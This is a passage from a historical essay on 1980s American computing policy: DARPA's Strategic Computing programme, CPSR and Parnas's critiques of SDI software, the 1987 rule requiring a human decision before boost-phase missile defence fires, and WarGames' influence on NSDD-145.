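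McCarthy also objected to the "apocalyptic language" people used about Japan, as if only one country's computer industry could survive. Western computer scientists had used the project to spur on their governments. He did not dismiss Japanese competition, and he agreed that American industry had serious weaknesses. He joked that if America matched the forty engineers in proportion to what its universities produced, it would send twenty engineers and twenty lawyers. But he thought the best response was to let researchers propose their own projects and have funders choose among them. He was not a disinterested judge either, since this arrangement would have suited his own work on common sense in computers.

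### Did threats replace promises?

Garvey fits Feigenbaum's campaign into a longer history of how AI researchers raised money. In the 1950s and 1960s they did it by promising remarkable machines. When the machines did not appear, DARPA's predecessor cut their contracts, and such promises no longer persuaded funders. The roboticist Hans Moravec later described researchers who felt they could not promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, and so promised more. On Garvey's account, Feigenbaum instead warned that Japan would make AI work, which might persuade officials who no longer funded research on the promise of American success.

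Cooper's admission and McCarthy's remark about scientists spurring on their governments support part of this thesis. Kahn's "last bastion" is this kind of threat. The change of tone was also useful to people who had lost money in the 1970s.

Feigenbaum's book cannot have started the American programme, because Kahn had already used the Japanese threat in a draft in September 1982, before the book came out. The meeting of company leaders that led to their joint venture, MCC, took place early in 1982, although Garvey writes that the United States responded to the book within months with MCC and Strategic Computing. Feigenbaum's earlier lectures could have had some effect, but he was not the only person raising the alarm. Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote to the presidents of computer companies and worked with Cooper and Kahn. He thought that the Japanese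 had taken their ideas from MIT and would get them to market first. The book helps more to explain why Congress was so receptive in 1983 than why DARPA had a programme to offer it.

DARPA's proposals still made many promises, including a computer that could recognise 10,000 spoken words in an office and follow connected speech from any speaker. Threats gave officials a reason to fund AI quickly, but only if they believed that it could be built. Someone who thought that expert systems would never be very useful had no reason to fear that Japan would build better ones.

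Garvey has weaker evidence for treating the campaign as a calculated plan. It includes a 2007 oral history in which Feigenbaum recalled that his audiences were very interested in Japan's rise. This shows that Feigenbaum knew what would hold their attention, but not that he disbelieved what he told them. If he expected the Japanese project to succeed, he could have sincerely praised it in Tokyo and warned about it at home.

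### Ripe technology and the historians' verdict

Many of the programme's veterans explained it more simply. They said that the technology was ready and that neither promises nor threats mattered much. Engineers were learning to put up to 100,000 transistors on a chip. The fastest computers sent almost everything through one processor and were approaching a limit set by how fast signals could travel. It therefore made sense to try machines with many processors working at once, which might at last be powerful enough for AI. Expert systems had also begun to earn money.

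This explains the choice of subjects well, since they remained much the same in all three drafts, but it explains less well why the programme was so large and why the government took it on. The companies that Cooper consulted did not think the field was ready for large investments. When a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the military uses of the new technology in December 1984, two of its members doubted that AI was as advanced as DARPA claimed. One of them, Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. Computers were also far less powerful than the human brain, which by one estimate that Roland and Shiman cite performs 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. A large computer of the late 1970s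 performed about 2 × 10⁷, fifty billion times fewer.

Judgements about which technologies were ripe were also partly subjective. The advances that Kahn's circle considered ripe were the ones they were working on. While Kahn was deciding which technologies were about to take off, the personal computer was doing so, but most computer professionals, including those at DARPA, looked down on it. Private companies soon spent far more on developing it than DARPA spent on Strategic Computing.

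In their conclusion, Roland and Shiman decline to choose between technology and politics. They trace the programme to four things that came together in the early 1980s:

- Kahn and his colleagues believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready to advance, and could produce intelligent machines if someone combined them.
- Reagan was willing to spend heavily on defence research.
- Japan had announced the Fifth Generation, which alarmed many in Congress more than the Soviet Union did and gave researchers a lever for obtaining money.
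- Kahn and Cooper had different ideas of the programme, which made them effective in selling it and less effective in running it.

The historians think it is futile to guess whether the programme would have existed if one of these factors had been missing. They suspect that Strategic Computing was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", and they ultimately describe it as a pot of money that supported research. A participant at a 1985 conference had already called it a success because "we've got the money".

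### Super intelligent computers as an attraction

Fear of an AI takeover is not among the four causes, and it does not appear in Roland and Shiman's account of the three drafts or of what DARPA told researchers, the administration and Congress. Nobody in that account argues that America should build intelligent machines to learn how to control them, or that it should hold back because they might be uncontrollable.

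The wording of the May 1983 draft is stronger evidence than this silence. Kahn wrote the draft for Cooper, who was looking for language that would appeal to Congress and the Pentagon. Its subtitle was *A Program to Develop Super Intelligent Computers with Application to Critical Defense Problems*. Both men evidently thought "super intelligent" would attract support, since it would have been a strange phrase to choose if either had expected those readers to be frightened by machines cleverer than people.

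The phrase also meant something more modest than it does to a modern reader. Kahn explained in the draft that he meant a family of machines for different jobs, such as processing signals, searching databases and drawing pictures, rather than "a single box full of microelectronics which fills all needs". These machines were far from the ultraintelligent machine Good had imagined. One goal was to recognise military hardware a mile away with 90 per cent accuracy.

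Cooper also promoted machine intelligence as an advantage. In June 1983 he told Congress that ordinary supercomputers, which do long numerical calculations for scientists, were of little use to the armed forces. He said the programme would build machines that worked with symbols and could finally realise the potential of AI. According to Roland and Shiman, officers saw in the plan the same walking war machines that alarmed the campaigners of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, but the officers liked them. The campaigners' opposition even raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon.

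DARPA had a tradition of keeping people in charge of computers, which a historian could mistake for a response to fears that machines would take over. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who set up its computing office in 1962, wanted machines to extend human intentions. In a 1960 paper, he hoped that brains and computers would soon work together so closely that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He was motivated by enthusiasm for what people could do with computers. The pilot's associate and the battle management system belong to this tradition, since both were meant to help a person decide. The land vehicle does not, since it was meant to find its way and avoid obstacles without a driver.

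One change between the drafts is consistent with fear of an AI takeover. The May draft had "Super intelligent" in its subtitle, but by October the phrase had gone from the title and the plan promised "New-Generation Computing Technology". Someone may have thought the phrase alarming, but they may equally have thought it boastful or wanted to echo Japan's Fifth Generation. Conway was also rewriting everything else in the plan. DARPA was not avoiding the idea of intelligent machines, because the October plan still had "machine intelligence technology" at the top of its summary diagram of the programme.

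How much this silence proves depends on whether Roland and Shiman would have reported such a fear if they had found one. They summarised the drafts rather than reprinting them, so they could have left out a cautious sentence, and they were not looking for worries about runaway machines. But they were interested in the planners' personalities and politics, often against the planners' wishes, and they included odd details such as the Disney World membership card that Squires wore round his neck. They would have had good reason to include a DARPA manager who feared the machines he was funding. It is harder to say what the missing files contain. The most useful would be the e-mail and working papers from Conway's weeks at the contractor's offices, where her team must have discussed what to call the programme and how to describe it to Congress.

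## What critics inside computing feared, and what they changed

Lynn Conway came to DARPA from Xerox, and some of the strongest critics of the plan she rewrote worked at Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto. They understood the technology as well as the planners did. They may also have had leverage over the programme, because DARPA needed computer scientists to carry it out.

### From a mailing list to a campaign

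In October 1981, researchers at PARC set up an electronic mailing list for colleagues worried about nuclear war. One of them was Severo Ornstein, who had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computerised air defence system. People from Stanford University soon joined. PARC was known as a place to work on computers without pressure to apply for DARPA's money, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history that draws on the group's archives and interviews with seven leading members.

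In June 1982 the members named themselves Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), after a group of doctors who campaigned against nuclear war. They incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme to defend against nuclear missiles, and seven months before DARPA issued its plan for Strategic Computing. Their worry therefore predated both programmes. Their first annual report, quoted in SNAC's archival record *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, gave their primary concern as the growing role of computers in the arms race.

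CPSR's members disagreed about whether to argue that military computing was wrong or only that it would not work. Lucy Suchman, who helped run the Palo Alto chapter, led discussions on the question. Brian Smith, CPSR's first president, strongly favoured the technical argument. That argument suited a group that did not ask its members to share a political outlook, and it relied on knowledge that the public expected them to have.

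CPSR's influence was limited from the start because, as a non-profit, it could educate people but not lobby for particular laws. It also did not reach its peak of 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members until 1988–89, long after DARPA had chosen Strategic Computing's first projects.

### The case against Strategic Computing

According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR objected to the programme for two reasons. First, it argued that because military applications drove the plan, people who designed chips or studied language for DARPA would eventually help to build "killer robots". Second, it feared that machines would make life-and-death decisions. Critics expected the unmanned scout vehicle to become a robot tank, and they asked who would write its rules for opening fire and how it would recognise friendly soldiers or children in its path.

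Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made the case at length in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. In February 1985 they published an assessment for computer scientists, which the magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted. They wrote that they had no quarrel with military projects as such and did not question the power of AI as a new technology. They objected only to greater reliance on automated decisions in critical military situations. Some members with anti-war roots must have objected to more than that, so critics, like officials, could give narrower reasons than the ones they acted on.

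DARPA had written that faster battles forced commanders to rely on computers, but that existing computers could not handle unpredictable events. It said people could handle such events, but not the speed and complexity of battle, and concluded that the armed forces needed a new kind of computer. The three critics replied that in some circumstances there may be no way for either computers or people to make reliable decisions.

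Their main evidence was the difficulty of giving computers common sense. Someone who gives a friend directions does not mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because the friend will know what to do about them. Nobody can list in advance all the knowledge that might matter, and people seldom notice they are using it. The critics wrote that the expert systems of the day lacked the common sense of even a small child. DARPA itself had called war increasingly unpredictable, and the critics wrote that a system without common sense could behave bizarrely when something unforeseen happened.

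This argument was strong on expert systems but less fair to the plan. The critics wrote that DARPA was promoting the view that machines could largely, if not totally, replace people in critical decisions. But two of DARPA's three military projects were designed to advise people. The battle management system, for example, was to suggest courses of action and explain its reasons. Missile defence was the exception, and DARPA presented it as an extreme case.

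The critics' case is stronger if a computer meant to advise can in practice end up making the decision. The computer scientist Alan Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, pointed out that people have less time to check a computer's output as the volume of data grows and deadlines shorten. An officer with two minutes to act on a recommendation may have no real chance to overrule it, even with the authority to do so.

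### DARPA's answer

Roland and Shiman describe no point-by-point reply from DARPA to the assessment. DARPA's best-known answer came in April 1984, when its director, Robert Cooper, and other officials discussed missile defence before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. They acknowledged that lasers in space might have to fire at rising missiles too quickly for the White House to decide, and that a computer might have to make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said he did not want Cooper running the programme.

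Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quoted the exchange as a sign that Cooper thought computers could correct human judgement. It is poor evidence of his beliefs, because he privately opposed SDI and did not think it would work. Roland and Shiman describe him as trying to be a good soldier while growing increasingly irritated with the senators' questions. But CPSR's members did not know that, and they concluded that he could not be trusted with Strategic Computing either.

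DARPA gave its more considered answer in the plan itself, arguing that without better computers, leaders would have to rely on people alone in situations that were becoming too fast and complex for them. The critics thought more technology would make those situations worse. They traced the speed and complexity to earlier weapons and wanted governments to treat the problem as political.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

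The critics had a real example of a computer system falsely reporting an attack. At 1:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The screens cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union, and a display at the Pentagon showed another submarine attack. About 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii.

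Officers at three command posts conferred by telephone and doubted the attack was real. NORAD, the command that supplied the warnings, had no sign of any missiles, the posts were seeing different things, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern. The officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would recur. It did three days later, and the crews went back to their aircraft.

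Borning, who relied mainly on a report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, traces both alarms to one faulty chip in a communications computer. To check that its lines were working, the computer constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zero as the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced the zero with random digits. The designers had left out the standard checks that would have caught the error.

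The alarm of 9 November 1979 started when someone used a computer connected to the live warning system to run a test tape of a simulated attack. The alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighter aircraft took off. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon, and the system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty because the people who specified its behaviour had not considered the moon.

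None of these machines was intelligent or came close to starting a war. Borning judged that the United States was nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980, because its procedures gave people time to notice that something was wrong and required confirmation from a separate set of sensors. That supports the critics' demand to keep people involved in the decision, but it also shows that the existing safeguards had worked.

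Borning was more worried about a crisis. Officers who already expected an attack would be slower to suspect that a warning was a computer error, and each side might mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. New missiles in Europe gave the Soviet Union twelve minutes' warning or less. Some strategists favoured launching on warning, which means firing back before the enemy's missiles land. This would remove much of the time people had used to catch the earlier errors. People in Britain had the same worry. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay on a University of Edinburgh website, attacks the assumption that engineers could build expert systems to play a crucial part in decisions to fire nuclear missiles.

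Unlike the fear of an AI takeover, the fear of accidental war was based on incidents that investigators could trace to a particular chip or tape.

### Parnas and the software that nobody could test

The most damaging criticism came from David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada. He did not oppose military research and had worked for more than eight years on programs for military aircraft. On 28 June 1985 he resigned from the panel that advised SDI's managers on computing for battle management. Charles Mohr (1985) reported in the *New York Times* article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that the panel had nine scientists, including Parnas.

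In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, eight short essays he sent with his resignation, Parnas (1985) explained why software is less reliable than other engineered products. In most older products, a small change in conditions produces a small change in behaviour. If a beam holds ten tonnes, an engineer can expect it to hold nine. Engineers cannot assume this of software, because changing a single digit can send a program down a different path. Testing every case is also impossible. A program with only 30 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Programmers therefore release software with errors and correct them as users run into them.

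Programmers of a missile defence system could not know in advance how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave, or which satellites would survive the opening of an attack. They could not test the whole system in realistic conditions, and the war would end before they could repair anything. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have confidence in the system. He wrote that he could not build it even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect another twenty years of research to change that.

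He thought AI would make matters worse. The rules that specialists gave the builders of expert systems turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and the builders added a new rule whenever the program failed, so its behaviour became hard to predict. He had read that the program that configured Digital's VAX computers, the standard example of success, had become extremely hard to maintain. He also doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, so missile defence might have no specialists to supply the rules.

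The rest of the panel answered in December 1985 with the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*. They thought engineers could produce the software using technology that could be developed within several years. But they agreed with Parnas that software faced strict limits in complexity and reliability, and that only a war could fully test it. They proposed changing the design of the defence so that it demanded less of its software.

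| Difficulty | Parnas's argument | The panel's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Nobody could test the system realistically before using it | Test small parts, simulate many attacks, and feed simulated data to the system in orbit |
| Complexity | The software would be the largest project ever attempted | Let groups of satellites act with little coordination |
| Unknown weapons | Programmers must guess how enemy missiles and decoys will behave | Keep changing the system as the threat changes |
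| Damage in battle | Nobody could predict which parts would still work | Spread the functions so that a local loss does little harm |

The panel's argument depends on failures being independent. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect about four-fifths of a large number to do so, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The panel wanted a defence whose parts were similarly independent, so that testing a few would show how all of them would perform. It estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent in some cases, so giving it up was reasonable. The analogy is weaker for software, because copies of the same program contain the same mistakes, and a decoy that fooled one group of satellites might fool them all.

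The two sides also had different standards of success. Parnas judged the system by Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. Someone could accept both arguments, because they concerned different aims.

John McCarthy, the AI pioneer, objected to the word "impossible". In *Computing for SDI*, a draft of July 1985, he wrote that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas had already answered the general point in his essays, arguing that a proof can show only that a program matches its specification, and that in this case nobody knew what to specify.

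Parnas gave up a place on a well-funded project when he resigned, which is good evidence that he was sincere. Finn and DuPont quote him as having seen "the dollar figures dazzling everyone" at the panel's first meetings. The panel worked for the office that ran SDI, which is a reason to be cautious about its optimism, but its concessions to Parnas went against that office's interest.

### Unreliable machines given authority

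CPSR and Parnas feared that people would hand decisions to machines that were not good enough to make them. This differs from the fear of a takeover, which is about machines capable enough to take decisions away from people. A machine with dependable common sense would have removed much of CPSR's objection to automated decisions, but it would have made a takeover seem closer to someone who feared one.

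The critics had a low opinion of AI, so it is unlikely that they were expressing fear of a machine takeover in technical language. Ornstein complained of its "false promises and hype". Parnas compared artificial intelligence with artificial flowers, which look real only from a distance. Joseph Weizenbaum was also sceptical of such promises. "The Computer in Your Future", his review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book on Japan's project, appeared in *The New York Review of Books* on 27 October 1983, one day before DARPA issued its plan. In it he reminded readers of what Simon and Newell had claimed a quarter of a century earlier. This was a reason to doubt that Japan would soon build intelligent machines, and so a reason not to fear either the machines or the Japanese lead.

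The fears do overlap. Borning wanted "reliability" to cover what the designers should have intended as well as what they did intend, which is close to Norbert Wiener's warning about a fast machine that pursues the wrong purpose. Both fears also give people a reason to demand that a human make the final decision.

### What the critics changed

Critics could have affected Strategic Computing's budget, applications, wording or recruitment of researchers. There is no sign that they affected the budget. Congress approved the programme in December 1983, before the assessment appeared, and federal spending on AI more than doubled between 1984 and 1988. Spending might have grown faster without the criticism, but Roland and Shiman mention no money that DARPA lost because of it.

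In December 1984 the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* endorsed all three applications DARPA had chosen and proposed others in war games, logistics, electronic warfare and missile defence. Cooper and his superior had paid for the study to strengthen their case. Roland and Shiman conclude that the two members who doubted that AI was ready had little power to shape the programme, because DARPA had already started it and their objections appeared deep inside a favourable report.

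The government separated SDI from Strategic Computing by moving missile defence research out of DARPA into an office of its own. Roland and Shiman attribute the move to the White House's fear that hostile Pentagon officials would stifle SDI, though it looks like a concession to CPSR's members, who suspected that Strategic Computing was a cover for SDI. They add that Cooper was glad to be rid of the missile defence technologies. He recalled, "I dumped as many of those as I could."

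It is harder to tell whether the critics influenced the wording of the plan, because its author, Conway, could easily have known what her colleagues at PARC feared. The mailing list there was almost two years old when she left Xerox. Her draft dropped "super intelligent" from the title, but it also put the military applications first, which CPSR would not have wanted. If she did know about the worries at PARC, they did not lead her to play down the plan's military uses.

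DARPA had little trouble finding researchers. Its established university laboratories, new companies and the aerospace firm Martin Marietta all applied for money. Some of the programme's supporters worked at PARC. Some individuals refused military funding, and Finn and DuPont report that some CPSR members lost opportunities as a result. Their refusal shows they were sincere, but they were too few to leave DARPA short of staff. CPSR's opposition even made the programme more credible in the Pentagon.

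The case that the software critics influenced missile defence is stronger. The Eastport Study Group thanked Parnas by name and gave the difficulty of the software as its main reason for recommending a different design. It also wrote that people had to keep control of strategic forces, though it thought a purely defensive system might need less human control. Congress later made its own rule about human decisions in missile defence. But the design advice may not have come from Parnas, because an official study almost two years earlier had warned against choosing the weapons first and adding the software afterwards. Notes from the group's meetings before and after he resigned would show whether he changed its members' minds.

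CPSR did claim a victory elsewhere. Finn and DuPont, citing Eric Roberts, CPSR's president in 1991, write that the group's analysis led the FBI to drop an upgrade of its national crime database. Roberts had an interest in saying so, but his claim shows that the group's leaders took credit when they thought they had earned it. Neither Finn and DuPont nor Roland and Shiman report a similar claim about a Strategic Computing project. Roland and Shiman write only that concern about the programme subsided as it and SDI diverged.

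## Laws, hearings and official assessments

In December 1987 Congress gave CPSR's members part of what they wanted by barring the government from developing a certain kind of missile defence that could open fire without a human decision. The rule applied to SDI rather than to Strategic Computing. It did not cut any budgets, so it does not appear in funding figures.

### A human decision before firing

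Section 224 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) bars federal agencies from supporting the development of any command system that would let certain missile defences begin directing lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". It applies to defences that attack ballistic missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes while the rocket's engines burn, or the post-boost phase, when the last stage releases its warheads.

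| Element of the rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies may not plan, fund or support development | Designers must include the human decision from the start | How Congress would learn of a breach, since the section requires no reports and sets no penalty |
| Boost and post-boost phases | A person decides when there is least time to do so | Later phases, when the warheads coast through space and fall |
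| "Affirmative human decision" | Someone must say yes; a chance to say no is not enough | Whether one yes can switch the system on for a whole battle |
| "Appropriate level of authority" | The person must have suitable rank or office | Whether that means the president or an officer on watch |

The third gap is the most serious. If an officer could activate the system at the start of a crisis and leave it to choose when to shoot, the rule would change little. Even if a person had to approve each attack, Borning's objection about short deadlines would still apply, because Congress did not guarantee that person time to think.

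The limit to the first two phases is the best clue that Congress feared accidental war rather than machines escaping human control. A rising rocket might be a test or be carrying a satellite, and attacking it close to Soviet territory could start the war that the defence was meant to prevent. A mistaken shot at an object falling towards Nebraska would be much less dangerous. Fear of losing control of machines would give little reason for the limit, because a computer that fires at falling warheads is no easier to control than one that fires at rising rockets.

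The same limit applies to the Senate hearing of April 1984, at which Robert Cooper and other officials said that a computer might have to decide to fire at rising missiles. Section 224 forbids almost exactly what they had described, but it became law more than three years later, and many other people had discussed automated missile defence in the meantime. The Eastport Study Group, for instance, had suggested in 1985 that a purely defensive system might need less human control than offensive forces, a less strict view than Congress later took.

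### The politics of the 1987 act

It is unclear who proposed section 224. The Congressional Record's *Space Policy*, an index to the 1987 debates, lists dozens of speeches about SDI but has no entry on human decisions and names no sponsor for such a rule. Members may have discussed it under another heading, such as the Defense Department's budget, or settled it in committee. The sponsors' reasons are most likely to be in the committee reports on the bill.

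The bill's passage is better documented. In May 1987 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to cut SDI's funds, as the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Halve ‘Star Wars’ Funds* reported. The House also voted 301 to 122 against early deployment of weapons that destroy missiles by colliding with them. Jack Kemp, the Republican who had proposed early deployment, said "this is not a technical debate, it is a political debate". The House passed the whole bill on 20 May by 239 to 177, according to Voteview, a database of votes in Congress. The two chambers then negotiated a common text, which the Senate adopted by 86 to 9 on 19 November (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 384*). President Reagan signed it on 4 December.

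The administration's main dispute with Congress was over the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting American and Soviet missile defences. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* on the Senate's version of the bill, the White House threatened a veto if Congress wrote a strict reading of the treaty into law, because that would have restricted the testing of weapons in space. When Reagan signed the final act, the White House (1987) announced that Congress had removed the objectionable arms-control provisions or changed them acceptably. The act he signed included Section 224. Either the administration had never objected much to the section, or negotiators had weakened it enough to make it acceptable, perhaps by confining it to the first two phases. Comparing the House, Senate and final texts would show which.

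The administration had little reason to worry about the rule, because nobody was close to deploying a boost-phase defence and designers could hope to fit a human decision into the system later. The same act authorised $3.9 billion for SDI, up from $3.6 billion the year before.

Many of the rule's supporters may have cared more about SDI than about computers. In the act's table of contents (U.S. Congress, 1987), section 224 appears among other limits on the programme. The section before it restricts the transfer of SDI technology to the Soviet Union. The two after it deal with the testing of anti-missile systems and forbid deployment unless Congress authorises it by law. A member who wanted to restrict SDI could vote for all of these without having a view on automation. This would fit Kingdon's account of proposals waiting for a problem. A member could also have supported section 224 for constitutional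 reasons, because a computer that started a battle would take a decision that belonged to the president or Congress.

These motives are compatible, and most involve some fear of automated weapons. There is no comparable sign of fear that machines would take over. Section 224's wording concerns command systems and levels of authority, and would apply equally to a simple timer and to a machine with common sense. The section is therefore good evidence that Congress was willing to restrain a military use of computers, and fairly good evidence that fear of accidental war was part of the reason.

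The rule seems to have attracted little attention once it was law. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (1988), a briefing for members three months later, reviews the legislation that shaped the programme. It has headings for funding, deployment criteria, the ABM Treaty and early deployment, but none for human control. This is weak evidence, since a short briefing has to leave things out, but it suggests that few people in Washington saw section 224 as a landmark.

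Section 224 has outlasted SDI, and an official compilation dated February 2025 still lists it as current law. Congress rewrote a neighbouring section on technology transfer after the Soviet Union broke up and repealed another on foreign contracts in 2011, so section 224 did not survive simply because legislators forgot the whole chapter. The rule also remains relevant. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Defense Department to design a new missile defence that would include interceptors in space able to hit missiles in the boost phase (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). Congress had the command systems of such weapons in mind in 1987.

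### What Congress asked its technical advisers

Congress had expressed concern about SDI's computers before it wrote section 224. In the law that continued government funding for fiscal 1986, it ordered its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study whether SDI was feasible and whether the system could survive and keep working after a surprise attack by an enemy with similar technology. In the accompanying conference report, Congress also asked whether anyone could meet the programme's software requirements.

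David Parnas had resigned from the SDI panel over that problem in June 1985, a few months before this request. The timing is consistent with his having influenced the request, and legislators may not have picked out a subject as technical as software without prompting. But others had warned about software before him, and the request alone does not show whose warning had reached them. The subject continued to come up in Congress. The Congressional Record for 11 March 1987 includes an article called "What About Software Testing?" alongside a Senate speech on deploying SDI.

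The Office's advisers published their answer in May 1988, five months after section 224 became law. They found a significant probability that the battle-management software would cause the defence to fail catastrophically. This summary comes from *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported SDI and disputed the finding. Heritage did not want to advertise the danger, but it had some reason to state the critics' claim strongly before attacking it.

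Parnas had feared a defence that would fail on the day it was needed. Such a failure is close to the opposite of a takeover, since the computer does too little rather than too much.

The contents of the Office of Technology Assessment's twelve-chapter report support the same conclusion. Separate chapters cover sensors, weapons, computing technology and software, and an appendix covers ways of making software dependable. Three chapters, on enemy countermeasures and on attacks against the defence itself, are almost empty in the public version, probably for reasons of secrecy, since Congress had asked for both a secret and a public study. This gap matters little here, because a worry about machines escaping control would belong in the chapters on computing and software, which are of normal length.

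The Office had meanwhile treated a different danger, the misuse of personal files by officials, in its 1986 study of electronic records.

These two reports show which dangers Congress was willing to pay its advisers to examine. They are weaker evidence of what the advisers believed, because each study had a defined task. An analyst who privately worried about machines more intelligent than people would have had no obvious place to say so in a report on missile defence or government files. The absence of takeover fears would be a fair test only if someone had asked the Office to study the long-term dangers of AI in general.

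### A president goes to the cinema

The best-documented case of fiction influencing American computer policy in this period is the film *WarGames*. In it, a teenager looking for new games to play breaks into a military computer by telephone. The armed forces have put the computer in charge of launching missiles because they doubt that their officers would obey an order to launch, and after the break-in it nearly starts a nuclear war. A frightened official could have concluded from the film that military computers needed better protection against intruders, or that computers should not control missile launches.

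The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) that films rarely influence public policy but that *WarGames* did so directly. The film opened across the United States on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it the next evening at Camp David, the presidential retreat.

On 8 June Reagan met cabinet members, military leaders and members of Congress at the White House to discuss nuclear arms. MEL Magazine, following Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, describes him putting down his index cards and asking whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot at length while they tried not to smirk. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, whether it could really happen.

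In the version given in New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, Reagan went on to specify the danger he meant, asking, "Could someone break into our most sensitive computers?" A week later, Vessey replied that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

The inquiry led to the classified National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. The trade blog Smarter MSP dates it to 17 September 1984. The directive set up the first central federal approach to protecting government computers.

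Of the film's two dangers, only the intruder influenced policy. Reagan's question and Vessey's answer were both about break-ins, and the directive dealt with the security of information systems. No one at any of these steps asked whether a computer should control missiles, although the meeting was about nuclear weapons and that question was more relevant to it.

This sequence comes closer to direct proof of influence than anything in the record of the AI programmes, because it has a dated cause, a reported question, an answer and a directive on the same subject. But nearly all of it rests on one author, Kaplan. The magazines and websites that tell the story mostly repeat his account, so their agreement adds little. The date of the screening has separate support, since The War Zone's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously* links it to the Reagan Library's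 list of films that the president watched. The exact words of the question have no separate support, and people tend to embellish anecdotes like this one when they retell them. Minutes of the meeting of 8 June, or the staff papers behind Vessey's reply, would show how much of the directive began with the film.

The government also had reasons to act without the film. Some scientists had worried about network security since the early days of the ARPANET, as FindLaw notes in its summary of Kaplan's book, and American intelligence agencies were already exploiting similar weaknesses in Russia and China. Those agencies were unlikely to have believed that their own computers were safe. Reagan's question probably determined when the issue reached the top of the government, and perhaps how forceful the resulting policy was, but it is less likely to have created the concern.

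The film took its central danger from one of those scientists. While writing the script, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes consulted Willis Ware, a computer security expert who knew that the armed forces kept secret and ordinary data on the same network. He told them the risk was real, according to *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG. Ware's worry reached the president through the film, after years in which experts had been unable to make it a presidential concern themselves.

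This makes *WarGames* an awkward example of public fear influencing policy. Reagan saw it on its second day in cinemas and raised it with his advisers four days later. The public had had almost no time to become alarmed, and nothing in Kaplan's account suggests that Reagan was responding to voters rather than to the film itself. Public concern may have mattered more over the next fifteen months, before the directive, when the film was a hit and officials were working out what to do.

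### How the machine got into the story

Some later writers have nevertheless presented the episode as a reaction to AI. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* says that the film's depiction of military AI frightened Reagan enough to prompt legislation. A few sentences later, it says he was reacting to the vulnerability of government networks, the explanation that Kaplan's account supports. The Modern War Institute's *Fred Kaplan Discusses Cyber Warfare Secrecy*, a summary of Kaplan's talk at West Point, says only that Reagan ordered his advisers to look into the threat from hackers. The story is easy to distort because the film does contain a dangerous computer, which modern readers are likely to find more interesting than the hacking.

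BGR mentions legislation, but NSDD-145 was an order from the president to his own administration. Congress did pass laws against computer crime in 1984 and 1986, and the film may have helped make the subject popular. Those laws punished people who got into computers without permission and did not address what a computer might do on its own. They fit the fear of intruders but do not support the claim that fear of an AI takeover produced rules.

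DARPA dropped "super intelligent" from the title of the Strategic Computing plan between the May and October drafts. *WarGames* came out in the same period and could have been a reason for the change, but there is no sign that Conway or Cooper mentioned the film. DARPA also kept and published the passages on automated missile defence, which are the closest thing in the plan to the film's computer. If the film had made Conway and Cooper cautious about machines in command, those passages should also have changed.

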